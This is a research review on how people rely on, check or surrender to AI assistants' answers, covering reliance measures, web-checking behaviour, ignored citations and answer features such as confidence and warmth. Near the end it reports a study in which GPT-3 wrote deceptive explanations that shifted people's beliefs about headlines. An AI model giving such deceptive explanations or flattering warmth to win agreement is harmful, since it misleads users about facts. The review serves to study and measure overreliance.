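A user may agree with an assistant because she would have given the same answer anyway. Most experiments therefore ask participants for an answer before they see the advice and again afterwards. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice and found that 20 used this kind of procedure. Eight of the 22 reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Neither measure shows whether the AI was right. The review excluded studies that used only such measures, so these measures are probably more common in the field as a whole.

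Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures based on whether the user's first answer was right and whether the AI was right. Relative AI reliance is how often the user changes to the right answer when she started out wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her answer when she started out right and the AI was wrong. If she changes to the right answer in 12 of 20 cases where only the AI was right, her relative AI reliance is 0.6. If she keeps her answer in 8 of 10 cases where only she was right, her relative self-reliance is 0.8. The ideal score on both measures is 1.

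On two-option questions these measures are H and 1 − F, counted only where the user and the AI disagreed at first. Berger and colleagues calculated both rates from ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and judging news headlines. On average, people in these disagreements adopted right advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. People were poor at telling good advice from bad, and too reluctant to take it, given that the AI was right in 77% of cases overall. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and people alone were 51% accurate, so people could have improved a great deal just by accepting more advice.

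Berger and colleagues found this resistance to advice in all ten datasets, including four in which different people answered with and without advice, so it is probably not just a matter of people sticking to an answer they have already given. For those four, they had to estimate the rates by comparing groups. Much of the advice was a bare prediction, such as whether a mole was malignant, and people may be less resistant to a chatbot that can argue for its answer.

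Measures restricted to disagreements leave out users who have a wrong hunch that the assistant confirms, even though these users have a particular need to check. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) justifies the restriction on the grounds that reliance isn't clearly visible when the user and the system agree from the start, which makes sense if the aim is to measure the AI's influence. Older measures include these users but count them as overrelying, even though they might have given the same wrong answer without any advice.

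Switching can also happen by chance. Someone who guessed between two options might guess differently the second time, whatever the assistant said. Jones and colleagues therefore compare the rate of switching with a baseline of

(1 − confidence) / 2

where confidence runs from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty. One way to arrive at this formula is to suppose that a person who is 60% confident sticks with her answer 60% of the time and tosses a coin the other 40%. She then switches 20% of the time. In their main test, Jones and colleagues used questions on which participants had little confidence, and the baseline averaged 40%. A persuader who won over half of these people would have beaten chance by only ten points. If their confidence had averaged 91%, as it did on other questions in the first experiment, the baseline would have been under 5%.

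This baseline is only as reliable as the confidence ratings. People who say they are 60% confident may switch more or less often than the formula predicts. A control group that answered the same questions twice without advice would give a more direct estimate.

Numerical answers allow a finer measure called weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a user guesses that a meal contains 400 calories, the assistant says 600 and she settles on 500, the weight is 0.5. The weight measures how far the advice moved her, but not whether she was right to move. She was right if the meal had 600 calories and wrong if it had 400. The weight is undefined when the advice matches her first estimate, because the denominator is zero.

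Studies of persuasion usually ask people to rate their belief in a claim from 0 to 100 before and after a message. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as positive if it went in the direction the persuader argued for and negative if it went the other way. A move from 30 to 55 counts as +25 if the persuader supported the claim, and a move from 70 to 55 counts as +15 if the persuader opposed it. In the paper's experiments, the persuader opposed the claim when people started above 50 and supported it otherwise. A participant whose first rating was unusually extreme might therefore drift back towards the middle without being persuaded and still get a positive score. To guard against this, some participants rated a claim while discussing an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

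Moore and colleagues also asked people to rate their belief after each message. In one analysis, about half of the participants barely changed their ratings, while the rest changed them a lot early on and then partly reverted. Ratings taken only at the start and end would have missed that early peak. However, many of the claims discussed were matters of opinion, such as whether social media is making people stupid. Belief change alone measures persuasion, and it is evidence about discrimination only when the persuader argues for true claims in some conversations and false ones in others.

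### Observing the check itself

None of these scores shows whether participants looked anything up, and the simplest way to find out is to ask them. Jones and colleagues told participants not to use outside sources, asked at the end whether they had, and promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. One person in the first experiment and three in the second said they had, and the researchers excluded them. The promise should have encouraged honesty, but nobody can tell how many others used outside sources without admitting it.

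Yazan and colleagues decided against asking after every question, because participants might tire of it or choose not to answer. General questions about attitudes are even less informative about checking. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in that behaviour. They accounted for only about 7% of the variation in how often people used the system's explanations.

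Clicks are harder to misreport, but they can miss a great deal. Yazan and colleagues put a "Web Search" button below their chatbot. In an early version, the button opened DuckDuckGo Lite, a stripped-down search engine, and pilot participants abandoned it and went to Google on their own. Counting clicks on the button would have missed those Google searches.

For the main experiment, they built a browser extension that recorded the address of each page a participant visited, which let them tell habitual checkers from people who never checked. It also distinguished AI tools from other websites, which matters because a second AI system may repeat the first one's mistake. The extension didn't record what people did on a page, so it couldn't distinguish someone who read the relevant paragraph from someone who opened the page and closed it. It also couldn't detect a search on a phone, a sum on paper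 or a comparison with something the user remembered. Participants could see the list of addresses and delete any they liked.

The time a user spends on an answer is easy to record but hard to interpret. Someone who takes two minutes may be working through the answer or may be distracted, and someone who takes five seconds may already know the subject well. Researchers also use time to exclude careless participants, which can remove some of the behaviour they are studying. Yazan and colleagues excluded people who had chosen the chatbot's answer to all six questions and finished in under 300 seconds, when the average was about 1,200. Some of those people had probably ignored the task, but extreme deference would produce the same pattern, so the rule may have made overreliance seem rarer than it was.

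Participants' stated reasons can add detail that logs lack. Jones and colleagues asked participants to explain each revised answer, and Yazan and colleagues asked at the end how people had decided whether to trust the chatbot. If a participant names a source and describes its contents, she has probably consulted it. But a participant who explains the answer well may only be repeating what the chatbot told her, as Dan did with his account of ibuprofen.

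Logs combined with stated reasons are better evidence than either alone, since researchers can use a log to confirm that someone visited the source she mentions. Even with both, researchers will miss checks that people do in their heads.

### Laboratory questions and ordinary use

Experimenters now have to work hard to find questions that assistants get wrong. Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions that earlier models had failed, but current models answered most of them correctly. They wrote five of their six questions themselves, looking for topics on which sources conflict or are only partly correct, and took the wrong options from common misleading search results. A participant who checked a wrong answer on the web could therefore easily find apparent support for it. Checking might work much better on an invented fact that no website repeats. One of the correct answers, to a question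 about forest area per person, also changed after the experiment had ended.

Jones and colleagues chose questions that people tended to get wrong. In a trial run with 90 students, average accuracy was 47%, slightly worse than guessing, and on one question it was 19%. If most people's intuition favours the wrong answer, a sound argument may seem less plausible, which could reduce the truth advantage. The results may not apply to subjects on which people's intuition is usually right.

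The stakes are also small. Yazan and colleagues paid £12.50 an hour plus £0.10 a question. At that hourly rate, two minutes of searching takes about 42p worth of a participant's time, so she might sensibly decide not to check. Marcoccia and colleagues paid $0.10 for a right answer in some conditions, took away $0.10 for a wrong one and paid nothing for "I don't know". Under those rules, participants gain on average by answering whenever their chance of being right is above 50%, and those who thought the assistant was 90% reliable would expect to gain eight cents by following it. Even these small sums made people ask for advice less often, which suggests that larger ones could have a large effect.

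Most participants in these studies also have little stake in the subject. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they examined used novices and that seven simulated the AI. A dermatologist treating a patient knows more than a novice and has more reason to check what the AI tells her.

Low stakes probably make people less careful than in ordinary life, but taking part in an experiment may make them more suspicious. Jones and colleagues told participants that "The advisor may not always be correct" and that they should think critically. Yazan and colleagues asked participants after every question which option the chatbot had chosen, and this must have reminded them that its answers were under study. If Levine is right that suspicion helps people catch lies but also makes them doubt truths, suspicion would change c and leave d′ about the same. Acceptance rates in the laboratory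 would then poorly predict acceptance rates at home, while estimates of discrimination might carry over better.

A high d′ can also come from participants' prior knowledge. A pharmacist can judge answers about warfarin from memory, but her score doesn't show whether people without that knowledge would look for a source or benefit from one. Some participants may also remember the correct answer and choose it without considering the assistant's claim. Asking participants for an answer before they see the claim, or rating their familiarity with the topic as Yazan and colleagues did, helps to identify such cases.

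To find out how much a source helps people tell the assistant's correct answers from its wrong ones, an experimenter would have to randomize both who gets access to the source and when the assistant is wrong. Comparing people who chose to check with people who didn't isn't enough, because those who check may know more, have more patience, or check only the answers that already seem doubtful.

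## When people check, and what they accept unchecked

Nobody can check everything an assistant tells them. Yazan and colleagues cite a finding that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. Checking every claim would take longer than doing without the assistant, so a sensible user leaves most unchecked and has to decide which ones to look up.

### When a check is worth the trouble

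Suppose a user will act on an answer unless she finds something wrong with it. Checking pays when

chance of error × chance of catching it × loss > cost of the check

The loss is what acting on a wrong answer would cost her. Suppose the assistant gets 10% of questions like hers wrong, a search would expose 80% of those errors, acting on a wrong answer would cost her $50, and she values the time a search takes at $2. A search would prevent an average loss of 0.10 × 0.80 × $50, or $4, which is more than her time is worth, so she should check. If the assistant were wrong only 3% of the time, a search would prevent an average loss of $1.20, and she would do better to accept the answer unchecked. The two amounts are equal at an error rate of 5%.

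Someone who follows this rule can end up accepting more wrong answers from a better assistant. Suppose she asks each assistant 100 questions. She checks every answer from the first, catches eight of its ten errors and accepts two. She checks nothing from the second and accepts all three of its errors. She is still better off with the second, because its three errors cost her $150, while the first assistant's two errors and the checking cost her $300. So we can't use the number of errors a person accepts to judge whether she checks too little.

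High stakes can make even a very unlikely error worth looking for. Suppose the assistant is wrong about a well-known drug interaction once in 1,000 times, reading the leaflet would catch nine in ten of those errors, and Ruth would pay $20,000 to avoid a serious bleed. Reading the leaflet is then worth $18 to her (0.001 × 0.9 × $20,000), well worth the minute it takes.

The rule leaves out the harm a check can do. If a search would also lead the first user to reject 5% of the right answers, and each rejection cost her $50, she would lose 0.90 × 0.05 × $50, or $2.25, per question. That would cut the benefit of checking from $4 to $1.75, which is less than the search costs. The rule also compares checking only with accepting. If a check is too expensive and the answer is probably wrong, she may do better to suspend judgement, declining to answer because she doesn't know enough.

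A bigger difficulty is that she has to guess the numbers. She seldom knows how often the assistant is wrong about her kind of question. If she assumes an error rate of 1% when it is 20%, she can follow the rule perfectly and still check far too little.

Researchers applied this reasoning to AI advice before most of the chatbot experiments. Earlier studies had often found that explanations didn't stop people from following wrong advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) suspected that the explanations had taken too much effort to use. In their five studies, 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how much people overrelied on the AI. A maze is an unusual case, though, because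 anyone can check a proposed route by tracing it, while checking the answers to many questions people ask chatbots requires a search.

### People who always check and people who never do

The chatbot in Yazan and colleagues' experiment was wrong on three of the six questions. The browser extension showed that 82 of the 199 participants visited at least one non-AI website on every question, and 63 did so on none. Only 54 checked some answers this way but not others.

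That pattern is very lopsided. Participants visited a non-AI site on about 55% of the questions. If chance had decided each visit with that same probability, only about six people would have visited such a site on all six questions and about two on none.

The accuracy of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether people visited a non-AI site. The estimated odds of a visit were 1.02 times as high for right answers as for wrong ones, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.7. The interval is wide because people who always or never checked provide almost no information about what prompts a check. The data therefore rule out a strong tendency to look up the wrong answers, but not a weak one. The same was true of visits to other AI tools and of follow-up questions to the chatbot.

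Participants probably couldn't have done much better at choosing which answers to check. They rated their familiarity with the topics at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the experimenters had designed the wrong answers to resemble the right ones. For example, someone who doesn't know whether dolphins or elephants passed the mirror test first has no more reason to doubt the answer "elephants" than the answer "dolphins".

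People's trust in chatbots predicted checking much better. In the statistical model, participants whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about one fifteenth the odds of visiting a non-AI site and about a third of the odds of visiting another AI tool. They also had 2.7 times the odds of sending the original chatbot a message, so some trusting users who wanted more information went back to the chatbot that had given the answer.

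Yazan and colleagues conclude that people's existing attitudes determine whether they check, but they measured trust at the end of the experiment. By then, participants who had looked things up could have discovered that the chatbot was often wrong, so checking may have caused some of their distrust. Prior attitudes probably still matter, since people who used chatbots more often also trusted them more, but the effect of trust on checking may be smaller than reported. The same problem affects the finding that people visited non-AI sites more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, because they rated the difficulty after answering.

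Participants described themselves as more selective than their browsing suggests. When the experimenters asked them how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 said they checked under certain conditions, 33 said they always checked and 51 didn't mention checking. Many of those 115 said they relied on intuition and looked up answers that sounded wrong. One of the more trusting participants wrote that they use ChatGPT all day, "so I kind of blindly trust it".

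Half of the participants used a chatbot that wrote warmly, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!". Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked. It roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with a wrong answer, but the evidence is modest (p = 0.03), and the effect on agreement across right and wrong answers combined was not statistically significant. People who knew more AI vocabulary, such as "token" and "hallucination", didn't check more, though they more often found the right answer when the chatbot was wrong.

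These figures probably overstate how much people check at home. Most people who opened the survey left when they learned they would have to install the extension. Those who stayed knew the extension was recording their visits, and they had a search button under every answer. Even so, 28% of them opened no other page during the experiment. The number of non-AI pages people opened didn't predict their accuracy, so visiting a website didn't necessarily mean they had checked an answer successfully.

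### Links that few people open

Many assistants now cite sources, which should make checking easier because the user doesn't need to think of a search. Yazan and colleagues' chatbot always supplied links, and the experimenters made sure the links in its opening answers worked. Yet only about 1% of the non-AI pages people visited, roughly 20 of 2,000, were ones the chatbot had linked to. Those who checked ran their own searches, which may have been wise, since an assistant that gives a wrong answer may also link to the pages that led to the error.

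In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) recorded how 12 undergraduates used the references in answers from nine AI systems. They asked the students to judge whether each answer was accurate but didn't mention the references. The rates at which students hovered over references and clicked on them were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. Students rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5 for most of the systems, including some with poor references.

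Twelve students are too few to support a general estimate, and a low click rate can have several explanations. A student who knows why leaves change colour can judge an answer about it from memory. ChatGPT also gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if the rate counts references, a student who opened one good source for each answer would have a click rate of only about 11%. Ouyang and Narechania suggest that users relied on how plausible the answers were, which fits the results, but the clicks alone don't establish it.

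Some self-reported figures are higher. The Brussels Times reported a survey of people in the United Kingdom by the Association of Online Publishers, in which 26% said they click on a chatbot's links to verify what it tells them, compared with 34% for Google's AI search mode and 41% for search results without AI. Publishers earn money from visits, so they have an interest in showing that chatbots take those visits away. Respondents may also exaggerate how much they check, in which case the real figures are lower.

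The same survey suggests that many people rely on the name of a source instead of reading it. If they recognised a cited source as trustworthy, 90% said they would believe the chatbot, compared with 25% for a source they considered neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. Some said that a highly trusted name was a reason not to check further. Relying on the publisher's reputation can mislead people even if the publisher is excellent, because the assistant may have misreported the page. The survey also found that 37% of respondents didn't realise that AI can make errors, which leaves them no reason to check.

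### Legal advice with real consequences

Even with something to lose, most people in one study of Reddit posts didn't report checking an AI model's legal advice. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, found 153 first-person accounts, posted from January 2023 to January 2026, of using an AI model for a real legal matter such as a debt, a tenancy or a divorce. About 17% of the accounts mentioned an independent check with a lawyer, an official source or another model. In 30 of the 153 threads, users asked other Reddit users to assess the AI's advice while they could still change course. At least 63% of the accounts reported neither.

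Owens and colleagues also say that people acted on the advice because it sounded like a lawyer and reassured them. But we can't infer that from posts that don't mention checking. Someone posting about how ChatGPT helped her recover a deposit has little reason to mention that she also read the tenancy law. The researchers acknowledge that people may have checked without saying so, and they treat their count of unchecked cases as an upper bound. The 30 threads have a different bias, because three of the six forums the researchers searched are for discussing legal questions. People who use AI for legal problems and never post on Reddit probably ask strangers for a second opinion less often.

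In 15 of the posts, the user gave the same problem to several AI models and compared the answers. One user described making the models "argue with each other". Comparing answers can expose a made-up court case if only one model cites it, but not a mistake about the law that all the models make.

The cost of a good check may explain some of the silence. Suppose a tenant thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI has misread her lease, a lawyer would catch the error 90% of the time, and the error would cost her $1,000. A consultation is then worth $180 to her. If it costs $300, she is right not to buy it, even though a 20% chance of error is alarming. Owens and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the Legal Services Corporation, which found that low-income Americans get no help or not enough help with 92% of their civil legal problems. Many of these users had probably turned to AI because they couldn't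 afford a lawyer, who would have been the best check. Reading the relevant statute is free, but a tenant without legal training may not be able to tell whether it supports the advice.

### Puzzles with a confident wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose answers anyone can check on the spot with basic arithmetic. Each puzzle has an answer that feels right but is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

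In the three main experiments and a small online replication, 1,372 people each attempted seven puzzles. Most could choose whether to consult an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the others, always with a short, confident explanation.

In the first experiment, people with access to the assistant opened it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The table gives the equivalent rates for all three experiments. Its last column shows sensitivity, d′, calculated from each pair of rates.

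| Puzzles on which people opened the assistant | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.6 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.2 |
| Experiment 2, 30-second limit | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.1 |
| Experiment 3, no incentives or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| Experiment 3, incentives and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.2 |

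Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as with a calculator. Across the experiments, when people opened the assistant and it was wrong, they gave its wrong answer 73.2% of the time. Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender.

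The researchers didn't observe how carefully anyone checked the assistant's answers, though. If a participant worked on the bat-and-ball puzzle, got the wrong answer of 10 cents, and then asked the assistant, which also said 10 cents, she would count as having surrendered. This probably happened often, because people without the assistant got only 45.8% of the puzzles right in the first experiment.

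When the assistant was wrong, people with access to it got 31.5% of the puzzles right, 14.3 points below the group without it. They had opened it on only 52.8% of those puzzles. If it made no difference on the puzzles where they didn't open it, its wrong answers lowered accuracy on the rest by about 27 points. So of every 80 people who followed a wrong answer, roughly 27 would have been right on their own, and the other 53 would have been wrong anyway.

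The assistant helped more than it harmed, even though it was wrong about half the time. People with access scored 71.0% when it was right and averaged about 51% over the two kinds of puzzle, five points above the group without it. If their behaviour stayed the same, access would have raised their scores as long as the assistant was right more than about 36% of the time. Access also made them more confident, with an average of 77.0% compared with 65.3% in the other group. Confidence didn't fall measurably among those who had received more wrong answers, but they had no feedback and may not have known that the answers were wrong.

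In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, up from 20.0%, and followed slightly more of its right ones. Because they received both money and feedback, it's unclear which helped. The combination also raised accuracy without the assistant from 42.4% to 64.2%, so people may have rejected more errors because they were working harder on the puzzles. They still got only 45.5% of the puzzles right when the assistant was wrong.

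### Giving up "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues measured how often people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave didn't. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using film questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people who could consult the model declined to answer 6% of the time, compared with 36% for those who couldn't. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. This time, people declined 3% of the time with AI and 44% without it. The researchers preregistered the other four experiments but not this repeat.

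In the other three experiments, some participants also faced the 10-cent rewards and penalties.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
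| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request, and people gave up answering "I don't know" just as readily. Unrequested answers, like the AI summaries that now appear above many search results, may therefore have the same effect.

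The share of correct answers fell from about 28% to about 10% when people used the AI. If they had used it only to fill gaps in their knowledge, those who knew the answer would still have given it, and the share would not have fallen. Many people must therefore have dropped an answer that they knew or would have guessed correctly. Yet in experiment 2, the only one of the five that measured confidence, average confidence when no money was at stake was 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it.

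Money had a modest effect. In experiment 3, Marcoccia and colleagues reminded participants of the payment rule before every question. Those with AI asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3 without money. They also declined to answer more often and got more right. The researchers had predicted that money would affect people with AI less than people without it, at least in how often they declined to answer, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments.

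Following the advice cost people money. In experiment 3, where money was at stake, people without AI answered 27% of the questions correctly and about 32% incorrectly, losing an average of about 3 cents over the six questions. People with AI answered 16% correctly and about 76% incorrectly, losing an average of about 36 cents.

### Surrender or a sensible habit

These experiments may show that people stop judging for themselves once a fluent answer is available. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that such an answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. But people may instead have been following a habit that usually serves them well, on questions that the experimenters had chosen or altered to make it fail.

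The cost rule supports the second reading. Suppose a participant with money at stake in the film experiments was 76% sure of the AI's answer, about as sure as people reported being. Correcting a wrong answer would gain her 20 cents, since she would avoid the penalty and earn the reward. If a search exposed 80% of errors, it would be worth 0.24 × 0.80 × 20 cents, or about 4 cents. At $12 an hour, that is the value of 12 seconds of her time. Even if she had known that the AI was wrong nine times in ten, a one-minute search would have cost more than it gained. But then she should have ignored the AI and either trusted her own memory or said "I don't know". Her mistake was to believe that the AI was reliable about film details, and the experiment had given her no evidence that it wasn't.

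The all-or-nothing checking in Yazan and colleagues' experiment could come from people weighing effort against benefit, as well as from mindless routine. All six questions were unfamiliar, paid the same 10p and took about the same effort to look up, so a person with no idea which answers were wrong would have had the same reason to check each one. People's decisions to check would differ according to how much they trusted chatbots and how they valued their time.

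People also changed their behaviour when they had more to gain, as the rule predicts. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong answers more than twice as often when they were offered twenty cents and a lottery ticket and given feedback. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI reduces people's willingness to use their judgement but not their ability to do so. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational".

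Some of the evidence is harder to explain as good sense. Checking a puzzle like the bat and ball takes seconds, and people who would have answered correctly without the assistant had the skill to do it. Even when Shaw and Nave offered incentives and gave feedback that showed the assistant made mistakes, participants who opened it followed 57.7% of its wrong answers. But participants lost no money for wrong answers, so for someone who couldn't solve the puzzle, following an assistant that was right half the time was better than leaving a blank.

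A better test would show people the assistant's record on the exact kind of question they were answering. If they knew it got nine in ten film details wrong and still repeated its answers, the surrender reading would be hard to reject. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. That experiment would show how common the behaviour is, but it wouldn't distinguish between the two readings, because both predict that people would follow a reliable assistant.

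On present evidence, the sensible-habit reading explains most of the results. This is only partly reassuring, because the habit is only as good as the user's estimate of how often the assistant is wrong. People who are good at film trivia will notice when an assistant confuses two films, and may trust it less afterwards. The 63 people who never opened a non-AI site, and anyone else who accepts answers on subjects they don't know, have few chances to notice errors. If they underestimate how often the assistant is wrong, they will probably keep underestimating it until an error harms them in a way they can trace back to the assistant.

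## Features of an answer that raise belief in it

A user who doesn't check an answer has little to judge it by except the answer itself. She might be more likely to believe it because of its length, how confident or friendly it sounds, or the reasons, links or AI-authorship notice that come with it. If a feature makes right and wrong answers more plausible by the same amount, she will accept more of both. This lowers her criterion, c, but doesn't change her d′, which measures how well she tells right answers from wrong ones. Her d′ rises only if the feature is more common, or more convincing, in right answers.

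### Length and fluency

A long answer can seem better informed than a short one. Petty and Cacioppo included a long list of points among the cues people rely on when they don't judge the arguments themselves. A reader might also assume that someone who has a lot to say about a subject knows it well.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how the length of an AI model's answer affects people's belief in it, using exam questions and trivia. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old. In three of the experiments, with 179 participants in total, the researchers had the models write each answer in nine versions, combining three lengths with three levels of confidence. GPT-3.5's long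 explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest versions had about nine words and gave no reasons.

People trusted answers with short explanations more than answers with none, and trusted answers with long explanations most. But the extra text didn't help them recognise errors. The researchers measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis favoured no difference over a difference by about four to one. Longer explanations therefore seem to have raised belief in right and wrong answers by similar amounts.

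The long explanations contained more reasons as well as more words, so people may have responded to either. An experimenter could separate the two effects by padding an answer with sentences that add no reasons.

Fluency, or how easily people read and understand a text, could raise belief in an answer by making it feel familiar. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people believe false information more after seeing it repeatedly. A common explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process and people mistake this ease for truth. If so, people might also believe a clearly written answer more the first time they read it.

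The effect of fluency on belief is hard to isolate because making a text clumsier usually also changes its length, tone or meaning, and Steyvers and colleagues didn't try to isolate it. But fluency is probably poor evidence of truth in AI answers. Danry and colleagues compared honest and deceptive explanations from GPT-3 and found no significant differences in word count, reading grade level, sentiment or subjectivity. They had only 28 explanations of each kind, so they could have missed small differences.

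### Expressed confidence

Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their answers by saying they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". People's estimates of how likely an answer was to be right rose strongly with each step up in confidence, for all three models and both kinds of question. The researchers varied the wording regardless of whether the answer was right, so it did not indicate accuracy. Relying on it was still a reasonable habit, at least if confident speakers are right more often in ordinary life.

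Telling GPT-3.5 to be unsure also changed the reasons it gave. One question asked what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together, and the right answer is their velocity. When told to be unsure of this answer, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Some of the loss of trust may therefore have come from invented doubts like this one.

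Researchers can measure something like a language model's confidence from the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. In this study, that probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs from 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did worse, with AUCs from 0.59 to 0.60. On the same assumptions as before, d′ was about 1 for the models and between 0.3 and 0.4 for the readers. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained information about errors that their explanations didn't convey.

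Readers of the multiple-choice answers also overestimated how often the models were right. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions to cover every level of model confidence. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right and PaLM 2 got 50%, so a reader who expected them to do as well as they did on ordinary questions would have overestimated them.

To see what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, the researchers reanalyzed only the cases in their data where the two had matched by chance. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and discriminated better between right and wrong answers. This was a simulation, since nobody in the study used an assistant designed to match its wording to its confidence, but the researchers say the result didn't depend much on where they set the boundaries between levels.

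Although the matched wording improved participants' estimates, it didn't raise their accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, where they chose their own answers after reading the model's. Someone who doubts one of four options still has to pick among the other three. When participants overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful to a person who can look it up or decline to answer.

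### Warmth

Sperber and colleagues described a reliable informant as both competent and benevolent. A friendly tone suggests benevolence, so a warm assistant might gain trust without seeming any more knowledgeable. Yazan and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse. In another study they cite, warmer chatbots made people see less risk but didn't make them more willing to accept the technology.

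In one experiment that held the content of the answers fixed, warmth about doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. The paper presents this as an effect on wrong answers in particular, but the estimate for right answers was almost the same (odds 1.9 times as high) and only just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The simplest reading is that warmth made people more likely to agree with any answer, right or wrong. That would increase overreliance and reduce underreliance, which would explain why warmth had no detectable effect on overall accuracy.

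The experiment may also understate the effect warmth can have, because people found even the neutral chatbot fairly warm. They rated its warmth at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.7 for the warm chatbot.

### Explanations and their logic

An explanation gives readers something to evaluate, but its mere presence may also influence them. Danry and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment in which people were more likely to comply with a request if it came with a reason, even a trivial one. If AI explanations worked the same way, they would persuade people whether or not their logic was sound.

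Danry and colleagues tested how an AI system's verdicts and explanations affect belief in a study of 589 people in the United States. Each person rated 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then gave its verdict on each statement, and the participant could revise the rating. The researchers randomly assigned some people to see only verdicts and others to see explanations as well. Everyone received some honest feedback and some deceptive feedback, in which the system called a true statement false or a false one true. GPT-3 wrote the explanations by completing the phrases "This is true because" and "This is false because". The researchers ranked the explanations for relevance, checked their accuracy and logic, and kept one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines.

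The paper's abstract gives a total of 11,780 observations, which matches 20 ratings from each of 589 people. The methods section gives totals of 23,840 and 23,980, and in one place gives 11,780 as the number for headlines alone. The results below are for headlines.

A deceptive verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. Honest verdicts made people's beliefs more accurate, with or without explanations. The verdict therefore accounted for most of the effect, though a deceptive explanation made a wrong verdict considerably more harmful.

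Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. Danry and colleagues, who hadn't preregistered this comparison, suggest that deceptive explanations, like fake news, may benefit from being novel and emotional. But the rating scale could account for much of the difference. If a reader gives a true headline a 4, an honest explanation can raise her rating by at most one point, while a deceptive one can lower it by up to three. People who already leaned slightly towards the truth would have moved further when deceived, even if they found both explanations equally convincing, so the result doesn't show that false reasons are more persuasive than true ones.

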